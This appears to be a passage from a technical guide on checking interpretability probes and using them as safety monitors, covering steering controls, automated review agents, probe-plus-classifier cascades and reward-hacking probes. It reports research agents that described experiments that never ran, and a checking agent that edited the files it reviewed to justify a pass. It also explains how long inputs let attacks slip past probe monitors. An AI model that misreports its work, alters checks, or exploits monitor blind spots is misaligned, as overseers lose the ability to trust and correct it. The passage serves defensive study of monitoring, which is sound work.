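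The gap between probes and simple text classifiers can be even smaller for harmful requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on pairs of public datasets, one harmful and one harmless, and got accuracies above 98%. Classifiers that used only single words and short word sequences scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. Such datasets can't show whether a probe detects harm or only vocabulary.

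To test whether probes that detect harmful requests were relying on phrasing, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep the sentence structure, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes correctly classified only 8–37% of the new requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased a sample of these requests, the probes classified 83–100% of them correctly. The probes had therefore relied heavily on the way harmful datasets phrase their requests.

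Other probes do detect more than surface wording. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used XSTest, a set of prompts in which alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts, such as a question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt it was not trained on. The best text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.728, while the probes on four models scored between 0.878 and 0.931. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes predicted which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, they were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for each of two text classifiers, one using word sequences and the other sentence embeddings.

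A fair baseline needs the same information as the probe. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) compares probes that predict later events in a story with text-only predictors. Both get the story's text up to the same character position, and the researchers count a probe as better only if it beats two text predictors. Even then, they conclude only that it beats those two. The model computes its activations from the text, so a better text classifier might find the same information. If a simple baseline matches the probe, the score is no evidence that the probe uses a different cue, although it might.

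### Data from a different source

Both a probe and its baseline can rely on quirks of a single dataset, so the next check uses data that other people collected differently. Wang and colleagues trained probes on one pair of datasets and tested them on others. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B was 99.4% accurate on held-out examples from its training datasets but detected only 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a separate dataset. The best probe in this test detected 30.5%.

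A probe's error rates depend on a fixed threshold. A probe that misses almost every harmful request may no longer distinguish harmful from harmless requests, or it may still rank them well but give both lower scores. These problems need different fixes, so a script should report both the AUROC and the error rates at the chosen threshold.

Tsatsos found both problems. On OR-Bench, another set of harmful and harmless prompts, the probes' AUROC fell to 0.669–0.840, and their lead over the text-only classifier shrank from 0.15–0.20 to 0.03–0.20. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19–34% of those in OR-Bench. At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so a test with only ordinary instructions as negatives would have missed this weakness.

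When several datasets are available, software can hold out each one in turn. *Latent Undertow* (2026) did this with 29 datasets, training every probe on 28 of them and testing it on the remaining one. The best design had an average AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.998 when the training and test examples came from the same datasets. The lower figure is a more realistic estimate of how well a probe will perform on data from a new source.

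A researcher can also write examples to test whether a probe relies on a suspected shortcut. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned AI, tested existing deception probes on honest text that looks deceptive, such as sarcasm, games in which every answer must be wrong, and translations of a deceptive line. The probes often had high false positive rates. If a probe passes such a test, it isn't relying on that shortcut in those examples, but it may still fail on data from another source.

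A probe needs the same check after the model is updated. Tsatsos trained probes on four models and applied them unchanged to versions that had been trained further. On XSTest, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, although the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC, so a pipeline should rerun the test instead of comparing directions. It should also recheck the threshold, because on the versions trained on another model's reasoning, the same probes flagged 38–68% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

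### Steering against a random direction

The checks so far test what a probe can read. To support a claim that the model uses that information, a researcher has to intervene on the model. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, describes a useful step to take before that. The researcher changes the input so that the correct answer changes, then tests whether the probe predicts the new answer without being retrained. This can expose a probe that relies on a chance correlation.

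Steering needs a control because a large enough push in any direction can alter the output. The usual control is a random direction of equal length, added at the same layer. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) tried to make Llama-3.1-70B use tools less often on 200 maths problems, using directions derived from activations that showed whether the model was about to write code or reason in words. Average tool use was 1.680 with a random direction. Steering with the difference of means reduced it to 0.235, or by 86%. The linear probe's own direction reduced it to only 1.235, or by 26%, even though the probe separated the two kinds of activation perfectly (AUROC 1.000).

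One random direction may have an unusually large or small effect by luck, so it is better to try several. If the concept's direction is no better than random, there is a 1 in 20 chance that it has a larger effect than any of 19 random directions. The script should also record whether the steered text is still fluent, because neither a reduction in tool use nor the steering scores in agent benchmarks would reveal damaged output.

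Steering tests whether one particular change to the activations has the predicted effect, and it can fail for several reasons even when the information is present. If a probe predicts the concept well on new data and passes the earlier checks, the information is there.

The probe's direction may be poor. A pipeline that steered Llama only with that direction would have measured a fairly weak effect and might have reported that the model hardly uses the information.

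The push may also be too small. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe classified statements as true or false with perfect accuracy. The researchers then steered at up to 8.6% of the typical activation's length, and none of 1,000 answers became truthful. With 95% confidence, this rules out an effect of more than 0.3 percentage points at each strength they tried, but it doesn't rule out an effect at higher strengths. A fixed push could help on some questions and hurt on others, leaving the average unchanged, so they also tried choosing the direction for each question based on its correct answer.

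Sometimes the direction overlaps with others that the model uses for its task. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examined a decodable signal for a type of error on medical questions. About 88% of the signal was shared with computation relevant to the task, and removing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. In such cases, steering also changes other computation and may not correct the error.

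The model may also store the information in more than one place. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that adding a direction reliably changed the language a model wrote in, but removing that direction did not completely erase the model's choice of language. The best layer for steering varied with the model and the pair of languages, so a test at one layer can easily miss the effect.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found the opposite mismatch, in which directions made a model perform a task even though the logit lens, which translates activations into likely next words, could not read the answer from them. A report should therefore give reading and steering results separately.

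### Models with planted answers

Each of these checks tests a single result. Researchers can measure how often an analysis method gets the right answer by training models to follow a known rule and seeing whether the method recovers it. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, in this way.

Each model makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten fields including price, colour and horsepower. Its hidden rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. Some models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and some learned no explanation. These differences matter because a tool that looks inside a model is of little use if asking the model works as well.

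An analyst model, GPT-5.1, was given ten of a target model's decisions, in most cases along with the output of one tool, and wrote down the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 then used that rule to predict the target model's decisions on 90 other inputs. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, with a 90% margin of error of about 2 points.

| Information for the analyst | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
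|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Also the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Also relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Also gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Also the logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Also SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Also circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| No analyst: vote among matching trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

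Asking the model worked best when it explained itself truthfully. Otherwise, the best tools were gradients, which measure how much a small change in each field would shift the answer, and relevance patching, a related method that estimates each field's contribution. The logit lens, SAE features and circuit tracing (which maps how features influence one another) did not reliably help.

The last row shows the result of a simple program that finds decision trees consistent with the ten decisions and combines their predictions by vote. The program doesn't use the model's internals, but it does about as well as gradients because it was written with the knowledge that the rule is a tree. Better use of the ten decisions could therefore provide part of the gains from gradients, which makes those gains less impressive.

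Relevance patching has a clearer advantage at identifying which fields the rule uses. On a score that combines missed and wrongly named fields, it reached 78.4% for models without explanations, compared with 68.0% for the voting program and 61.6% for the analyst with only ten decisions. Zhong and colleagues also found that whether a field was part of the rule explained 56% of the variation in scores for relevance patching and 19% for gradients, but at most about 2% for the SAE methods and the logit lens. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field it was applied to, whether or not the model used that field. The main comparison did not include trained probes, but a probe can have the same fault if it is meant to test whether the model acts on a topic and only detects that the topic is present.

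### An agent that tried 78 variants

Zhong and colleagues also asked a research agent, Claude Code, to build a better analyst. It tried 78 variants in about 25.5 hours for about $600. People managed the process and offered general encouragement but did not suggest methods. The agent combined relevance patching with automatically generated candidate rules, a structured verification step and a more compact format. It discarded more than 45 attempts, including some based on SAE features and attention weights.

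The final version predicted 82.7% of decisions on the car-buying models the agent had used for development, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching alone. In the two other scenarios, it predicted 80.6%, compared with 79.2%. These gains of 1 to 2 points are mostly within the margin of error. The score for finding the right fields improved more, from 80.1% to 85.0% on the development models and from 77.5% to 80.5% in the other scenarios. The agent found no new source of information. Planted answers gave it a reliable score to improve, and the separate scenarios showed that most of the gain did not come from overfitting to the development models.

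### How far planted answers can be trusted

A planted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than one that develops in ordinary training. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that each habit was about equally strong under every method. Activation oracles identified the habit in 41.1% of cases on average. When other models learned the same habits by imitating these models, the figure fell to 16.3%. A tool's score on models trained with a single method is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on models trained in other ways.

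Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models with a different method. The original models had lost some of their general abilities, and their conversation quality was 86% of the base model's. The new training restored much of this loss. The logit lens improved most on the models that recovered most, so its poor result in Pando may be partly due to damage from the original training.

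They also found that a single run of an agent can be misleading. They ran the same analyst, with relevance patching, five times on one model whose rule used three fields. It never recovered the full rule and gave a different version each time, with accuracies of 0.76, 0.87, 0.47, 0.57 and 0.77. The researchers dropped the highest and lowest scores and averaged the rest, which gives 0.70. Someone who ran it only once could have reported a near-success or a result worse than guessing. On a model with a one-field rule, all five runs were correct.

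### Having an agent rerun the study

An automated report can also describe experiments that never took place. In a talk called *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago described research agents that reported removing model components when their code had not removed them. One agent's "validation" only checked whether a component was on the list the agent had been given. Tan argued that the bottleneck was now reviewing experiments rather than running them.

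Tan's group built MechEvalAgent to do part of this reviewing. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which runs on Claude Code and answers a yes-or-no checklist covering three areas.

1. Coherence covers whether the conclusions match the results, the code follows the plan, the effects are large enough to matter and the report gives some measure of uncertainty.
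2. Reproducibility covers whether the code runs and does what the report describes. The same model also repeats the study in a fresh session without seeing the original report, and another agent checks that the results agree within 5%.
3. Generalisability covers whether the finding holds for at least one example on a new model or new data, and whether a new method works on a similar task.

The researchers tried it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 carried out by agents and 10 by people. Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility fault, and 80% had at least one coherence fault. None of the 20 agent projects passed the check on uncertainty. One report said its results strongly supported the proposed circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another gave a correlation of 0.66, but the repeat found 0.72 because the original code had used only the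 first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention.

MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of the checklist answers. It caught 67 of the 87 faults the experts found and reported 51 others that they had not. Versions that could read only the report, or read the code but not run it, agreed with the experts about 45% of the time. MechEvalAgent usually took under 30 minutes to check a project by an agent and about an hour for one by a person, while the experts averaged 2.2 hours per project.

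The 51 extra faults are probably not all real. Bai and colleagues counted a failure if any of three runs reported one, which catches more faults but raises more false alarms. When they required at least two runs to report a failure, agreement with the experts rose to 89.4%. Much of the disagreement concerned repeated blocks of code, which the agent penalised and the experts did not. The experts were also three of the researchers, with only one per project.

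Passing the generalisability check is weak evidence that a result generalises, since one suitable example is enough to pass. The agent sometimes tested only a broad claim, such as whether early layers have a similar function in another model. Rerunning an experiment also won't reveal a bad label or a missing control, because the rerun has the same flaw.

### Where automated checking becomes circular

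Software can run most of the checks above without supervision. A script can build a control task, train a text-only baseline, hold out each source in turn, compare steering with random directions and repeat an analysis five times. The results are measurements, so they don't depend on whether a language model rates the report as convincing. The swap test for attention heads has the same advantage.

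People still have to decide which shortcuts to test for. A language model can suggest others, but it may miss the ones it introduced when it wrote the examples.

A check is circular when it relies on the same judgement as the result it tests. If one model writes the test texts, labels them, explains the probe and scores the explanation, a misunderstanding of the concept can affect all four steps. MechEvalAgent's reruns have this weakness, because a new session of the same model may misread an ambiguous plan in the same way.

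A checking agent may also be lenient. Bai and colleagues noticed that their agent was reluctant to give negative feedback and used ambiguities in the checklist to award a pass. Early versions sometimes edited the files under review to justify a pass, although their instructions forbade this. Stricter instructions mostly solved the problem, but the researchers also restricted access to the files and used version control to reveal changes. Restricting access is more reliable than instructing the agent because it doesn't depend on the agent's compliance.

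A second agent added to check the first would also need checking, and Tan acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to evaluate an agent like MechEvalAgent. Researchers can partly solve this by planting errors in reports that people have already verified. They might remove a control from one report, swap two columns in another and shuffle the labels in a third, then count how many of these errors the checker finds. If it finds 40 of 50, it catches about 80% of such errors, with a 95% margin of error of 11 points. The test doesn't measure how well the checker catches kinds of error that nobody planted, so a person still needs to examine some real output.

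### A human spot check

Suppose a pipeline has written 100,000 explanations of features, and a person checks 300 chosen at random. If a share p of all the explanations is wrong, the chance that the sample contains no errors is about

(1 − p)^300

If the person finds no errors in the sample of 300 explanations, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%, because at that error rate a sample of 300 has a 5% chance of containing no errors. For any sample of n with no errors, the bound is approximately 3/n. Up to about 1,000 of the full set of explanations could still be wrong.

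Suppose instead that the person finds 12 errors. The best estimate of the error rate is then 4%, or 4,000 wrong explanations. If the true rate were 2.1%, only 2.5% of samples would contain 12 or more errors, and if it were 6.9%, only 2.5% would contain 12 or fewer. The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 2% to 7%, or 2,000 to 7,000 wrong explanations.

The precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the sample size, so 300 checks would be about as informative for a million explanations as for a much smaller set. The result also depends on how careful the checkers are. If they miss a third of the errors in the sample, finding none in 300 explanations shows only that the error rate is below about 1.5%. Checkers are likely to catch more errors if they judge each explanation before seeing the judge model's score, and if they are given texts that activate the feature weakly as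 well as strongly.

Random samples are bad at finding rare errors. Imagine that 20 of the 100,000 explanations describe a feature involved in deception as harmless. The chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 300/100,000)^20 = 5.8%

For a 95% chance, the person would have to check about 13,900 explanations. Yet these 20 errors may matter more than thousands of slightly vague descriptions, because somebody might rely on the wrong explanations when deciding whether a model is safe.

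Targeted sampling means checking the features where serious errors are most likely. Software could shortlist the 1,000 features that respond most strongly to examples of deception, or that change a model's refusals most when steered. If this shortlist includes 15 of the 20 errors, a random sample of 300 from it has a 99.5% chance of containing at least one of them, and will contain 4.5 on average. The shortlist should be based on the features' behaviour rather than their explanations, because a search for explanations that mention deception would miss the features that the pipeline had wrongly called harmless.

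A targeted sample can't be used to estimate the overall error rate, because it overrepresents suspicious cases. It also misses the five errors outside the shortlist. A sensible plan combines random and targeted samples, for example 300 random explanations to estimate the overall error rate and another few hundred chosen for their possible consequences.

### What an automated report should record

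MechEvalAgent expects a plan, a final report, the code and data, and a guide to how they fit together. A report on probes should also record enough for someone else to repeat the checks:

- the written definition of the concept, the source of the texts and labels, and the rule for splitting them;
- every probe, layer, seed and agent run tried, including abandoned ones, and the rule for choosing among them;
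- the test score with its margin of error, the threshold, and the false positive and false negative rates;
- the scores of the control task and the text-only baseline on the same test data;
- the results on each outside source separately;
- for any causal claim, the layer, direction and strengths used, the effect of several random directions, and any damage to the output;
- the name, version and prompt of each model that wrote, labelled, analysed or judged anything;
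- failed experiments and results that contradict the conclusion;
- the outcome of a fresh run from the saved code and data;
- how many results a person checked, how they were chosen, and how many were wrong.

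## Running probes automatically on live traffic

A probe that has passed its checks can become a monitor, a program that scores every request to a deployed model and acts on the score. Almost all live requests are harmless, so even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. The requests and the model also change over time, and there are often no labels to show that the probe has stopped working.

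### From activation to decision

A basic monitor adds four steps to the model's normal work.

1. While the model processes a request, software passes the activations from the probe's layer to the probe.
2. The probe scores each token and combines the scores into one.
3. Software compares the combined score with one or more thresholds.
4. It then allows the request, blocks it or escalates it to a costlier check.

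The model already computes the activations, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic. A linear probe needs about two operations per activation entry, a multiplication and an addition. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 entries per activation, a probe that reads every layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a separate 4-billion-parameter language model, which needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

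Probes that weight tokens by attention also take little compute to run. Kramár and colleagues point out that they don't require recalculating over the whole text for every new token. The probe's output is one sum divided by another, so software can keep both sums as running totals.

A monitor for requests can wait for the last token, but a monitor for replies may have to step in while the model is still writing. One solution is an exponential moving average, which updates a single stored number E after each token's score s:

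E(t) = α·s(t) + (1 − α)·E(t − 1)

Suppose α is 0.1, the alarm threshold is 0, and a long run of harmless tokens has brought E to −1. One stray token with a score of 5 raises E only to −0.4. A second such token immediately afterwards raises it to 0.14, which triggers the alarm.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 100 of a million requests are harmful, and that a probe detects 90% of harmful requests with a false positive rate of 0.5%. It flags 90 harmful requests and about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 5,090 flags are right, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 1.8%. In general,

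precision = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

where π is the share of requests that are harmful (the base rate), d is the share of harmful requests detected and f is the false positive rate.

AUROC doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on the base rate. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow normal distributions with the same spread, this probe has an AUROC of about 0.997. For half its flags to be correct at the same detection rate, its false positive rate would have to fall to 0.009%.

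A second check is usually an easier way to improve precision. If a language model reviews every flag and keeps 95% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones, about 86 true flags and 250 false ones remain, a precision of about 25%. The combined monitor detects 85.5% of harmful requests instead of 90%.

This calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors. If they tend to make the same errors, more false flags remain. The last row of the table shows the result if the language model keeps 30% of the false flags.

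| Monitor | Flags per million requests | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 5,090 | 90 | 1.8% |
| With second stage, independent errors | 336 | 86 | 25% |
| With second stage, overlapping errors | 1,586 | 86 | 5.4% |

Results from Kramár and colleagues suggest that probes and language models tend to make errors on the same kinds of request. Their selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts but 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they prompted to do the same job, flagged 0.3% of the ordinary prompts and 14.1% of the cybersecurity questions. If such questions made up 1% of harmless traffic, and the two systems' errors were independent within each kind of request, Flash would wrongly confirm about 1.5% of the probe's false flags. That is 3.5 times the 0.44% expected if their errors were independent across all harmless traffic.

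### The cascade for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a language model in a cascade with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. The system treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is at or below τ₁ and as an attack if the score is at or above τ₂. The language model decides the cases in between. Moving the thresholds apart sends more requests to the language model and uses more compute.

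The researchers tried all pairs of thresholds rather than using the simpler method of placing the two at equal distances from the probe's usual threshold, because the best range of scores to pass on need not be symmetrical. For example, the probe may be more reliable when it gives a very low score than a very high one.

On a weighted measure of error, the selected probe had an error of 2.64% and Flash 2.04%. A cascade that passed about 8% of requests from the probe to Flash had a lower error than either alone. A cascade could also beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of Flash's cost. If every request cost the same to check, sending 8% to Flash would cost about one-twelfth as much as sending all of them. The 8% and one-fiftieth figures may come from different threshold settings, or the requests passed to Flash may have been shorter than average.

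Beyond a certain point, sending more requests to the language model increased the error. The probe apparently classified requests with extreme probe scores more accurately than the language model did, so an operator should not assume that the more expensive model is always right. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave better results than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level, although the researchers did not count the cost of Pro's reasoning tokens.

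The ranking of these systems is uncertain because most settings had overlapping error bars, and the researchers warn against reading much into it. They also drew the cost curves from test data, though they consider this a minor problem because they varied only one quantity. The large cost saving is well supported, but the evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash is weak.

### How long inputs break a probe

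A cascade can only correct errors that reach its second stage. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe on short prompts and averaged its scores over all tokens. It missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts but 99.1% of attacks in long prompts, which were mostly ordinary code. Averaging in so much ordinary code gives these attacks low scores, so a cascade would probably have allowed most of them without sending them to the language model.

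The probe flagged 1.05% of short ordinary prompts and 0.5% of long ones. An operator who tracked only false alarms would have missed the failure and concluded that the probe worked slightly better on long inputs.

Replacing the average with the peak of an exponential moving average cut the linear probe's misses to 1.7% of long attacks, but the probe then flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of causing an alarm, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, while a million-token prompt has a 9.5% chance. Rolling windows with attention mostly avoided both problems, as described in the section on choosing probes.

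Language models can fail on long inputs too. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three models tested, missed 55.4% of the long attacks, compared with 13.4% for Pro and 6.1% for Flash. Sending every unusually long request straight to the second stage is therefore safe only if that stage has been tested on inputs of the same length. Error rates for short and long inputs need to be measured separately at each stage.

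### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues developed a cascade at Anthropic to detect when users get around Claude's safeguards to obtain help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Unlike the Gemini probes, which run only on the user's prompts, the cascade also scores the reply as Claude writes it.

Scoring an unfinished reply creates a problem in training, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two exchanges might open with the same harmless sentences before one of them turns harmful. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared opening. The researchers therefore averaged the scores over windows of 16 tokens and weighted the loss at each position t by

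weight(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(k))

where z(t) is the averaged score and the sum runs over all positions k. If three positions score −4, −4 and 3, the last one gets 99.8% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can thus give the harmless opening a low score at almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting puts nearly all the penalty on a confident false alarm.

The probe reads all layers of the model. On about 7,000 saved exchanges from people trying to get past the safeguards, it missed about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Both used thresholds that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The researchers cut the exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so the result is little evidence of how the probe performs on inputs near a million tokens.

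In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The cascade then uses a weighted sum of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Unlike the Gemini design, it has no upper threshold at which the probe can block an exchange by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three earlier ones. Testers looked for a method that would get a system to answer eight dangerous questions. The table shows how many methods got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

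| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The computing cost fell about 40-fold from the second system to the last. An updated classifier had already cut it threefold, so the cascade with the probe cut it roughly another 14-fold. This is consistent with the probe escalating only about 5.5% of traffic.

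The evidence that the last system is also the most robust is much weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious weakness. They would have found one or none about 48% of the time at the previous cascade's rate, which predicts 1.7 on average, and about 12% of the time even at the oldest system's rate. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards for testers changed.

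The refusal rates come from live traffic. For the last system, the researchers measured the rate during a month of shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores real requests but its decisions don't affect users. The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%. It doesn't measure missed attacks. At that rate, the system would refuse about 500 of every million queries. If 100 of the million were truly harmful, at least 80% of the refusals would be mistakes.

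The probe may also complement the classifier. On the attack data, their rankings of exchanges agreed less than those of two language-model classifiers, and combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone. This is encouraging for detecting attacks, but the comparison did not cover errors on harmless requests, which matter most to the base-rate calculation.

### Monitoring what a model leaves unwritten

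Monitors can also check for misbehaviour by the model itself. Developers often look for it in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more weight on monitoring activations because it is concerned that more of a model's reasoning will take place without appearing in the text (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These findings make probes more important, but they are not evidence that probes will catch reasoning that doesn't appear in the text.

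*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes for reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high score on a task without doing what the task's designers intended, for example by copying a remembered solution. Goodfire built a direction from the difference of means on simple synthetic code examples, then looked at which internet texts activated it most strongly. One was about computers designed to do well on speed tests, and another was about a machine-learning system that hid information it would need later.

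Top examples that share a theme are weak evidence by themselves, as Bolukbasi and colleagues showed with BERT. Goodfire offers stronger evidence, reporting that the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that language models miss when reading the chain of thought.

Reward hacking can be much more common than attacks on a public chatbot. Goodfire found it in 50–96% of runs by three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for agents. If half of runs involve hacking, a probe that detects 90% of hacks with a false positive rate of 20% would still have a precision of 82%. A probe far too inaccurate to screen public traffic could therefore be useful during training, where it could pause a run or reveal a task that rewards cheating.

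When the cheating is visible in a model's output, a simpler check may work as well as a probe. A small experiment posted on LessWrong, *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic problems, using an answer-checking program with a deliberate flaw. Probes detected the resulting hacks almost perfectly, but so did simple checks of the output, such as matching strings. The model learned only obvious hacks, so the experiment could not test whether probes have an advantage on subtle ones. The result is still a good reason to try an output check before building a probe.

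### What to recalibrate after an update

A probe's weights fit the activations of a particular model. If a new model has activations of a different size, the old probe cannot run. If the same model is trained further, the probe will still run, but its scores may change.

In the simplest case, the update adds the same vector δ to every activation. The new score is then

w·(x + δ) + b = (w·x + b) + w·δ

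Every score moves by the same amount, w·δ, so the ranking of requests and the AUROC stay the same, but the old threshold now has different error rates. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution and the threshold gives a false positive rate of 0.5%. An upward shift of half a standard deviation raises the rate to 1.9%, or about 19,000 false alarms per million harmless requests instead of 5,000. A downward shift would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through.

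Real updates can also change the direction that separates the classes, although Tsatsos's probes kept nearly the same AUROC through such changes. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) prepared a monitor on an early version of a coding model without using model-written examples of reward hacking. After reinforcement learning made reward hacking more common in a later version, the unchanged monitor still detected it and located where it occurred. This monitor tracks how a compressed summary of the model's internal states changes over time, so the result may not apply to a probe that scores tokens separately.

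If AUROC stays stable when the operator reruns the labelled test set on a new version of the model, a new threshold may be enough. If AUROC falls, the probe needs retraining. The operator should save the original texts as well as the activations, because getting activations from the new model requires running the texts through it.

Setting the threshold requires a large sample of harmless traffic. For a false positive rate of 0.5%, the operator can run the probe on 10,000 harmless requests and choose a threshold that 50 of the scores exceed. The 95% margin of error on that rate is about 0.14 percentage points. Reaching the same relative precision for a target of 0.05% requires about 100,000 requests.

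In a cascade, the operator also has to recheck the share of traffic the probe passes on, since a small shift in scores can overload the second stage. If the final decision combines the scores of both stages, the operator has to recheck their weights too. Shadow deployment can reveal changes in the alarm rate before they affect users. Traffic can drift without any update to the model, so the same checks should run on a regular schedule.

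### Which alarms should reach a person

Even with a second stage, people can't review every flag on a large service. At the rates in the worked example, ten million requests a day would produce about 3,360 flags. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take 168 hours a day.

In most of these cases, software can refuse a single answer, which does limited harm if the flag is wrong. A person should decide when the consequence is more serious, such as closing an account or reporting a user. A person should also review cases where the probe and a language model give conflicting results with high confidence, because at least one is wrong and the case may reveal a gap in the training data. Reviewing a random sample of blocked requests shows how often the system blocks requests wrongly.

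People should also hear about changes in the monitor's behaviour. If the alarm rate doubles after an update, the threshold has probably shifted, but there could be a real wave of attacks. A sudden fall is just as important and easier to overlook. In a training run, many alarms from one task may mean that the task is faulty, in which case one person can fix it instead of reading each transcript.

Missed attacks produce no alarms and, like other rare errors, seldom turn up in a random sample. In the worked example, the two stages miss about 15 harmful requests per million, so a reviewer would have to read about 69,000 unflagged requests to find one. Regularly sending known harmful test prompts through the live system measures the miss rate with much less work. These prompts should include long inputs and recently discovered attacks. Attackers adapt to defences, and Kramár and colleagues say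 their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

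## What automation saves and where human time is still needed

A probe can greatly reduce the computation a monitor needs, but only after the research is finished. Automating the research saves the hours people spend labelling examples, comparing probes and describing what they detect. It can speed up a single step enormously but a whole study much less, because someone still has to check the results, and faster experiments don't shorten that work.

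### The cost of labelling features

When EleutherAI released the first version of its explanation software in 2024, it estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, less than one cent per feature in either case. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000, or about 13 cents per feature.

At more recent prices, explaining all 131,072 features of a large SAE would cost roughly $300, and scoring the explanations would cost roughly $1,570. These estimates assume a small commercial model that costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. For each feature, Delphi's explaining model reads 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, or about 2,000 tokens with instructions, so a 50-token explanation costs about 0.2 cents. The scoring estimate assumes that the judge model reads 10,000 tokens and writes 400 for each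 feature.

A person who spent three minutes on each feature would need about 6,550 hours. At $150 an hour, that would cost nearly $1 million, compared with less than $1,900 for the software. But a spot check of 300 explanations at the same pace takes 15 hours and costs $2,250, which is more than the cost of writing and scoring all the explanations automatically.

### Success rates for different research tasks

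Labelling features is unusually repetitive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers a wider range of work and estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. From August to mid-October, the estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

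The difference matters because someone has to find out which attempts failed. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person has to redo every failed task from scratch. If the agent succeeds with probability q, the expected time is

0.5 + 3(1 − q) hours

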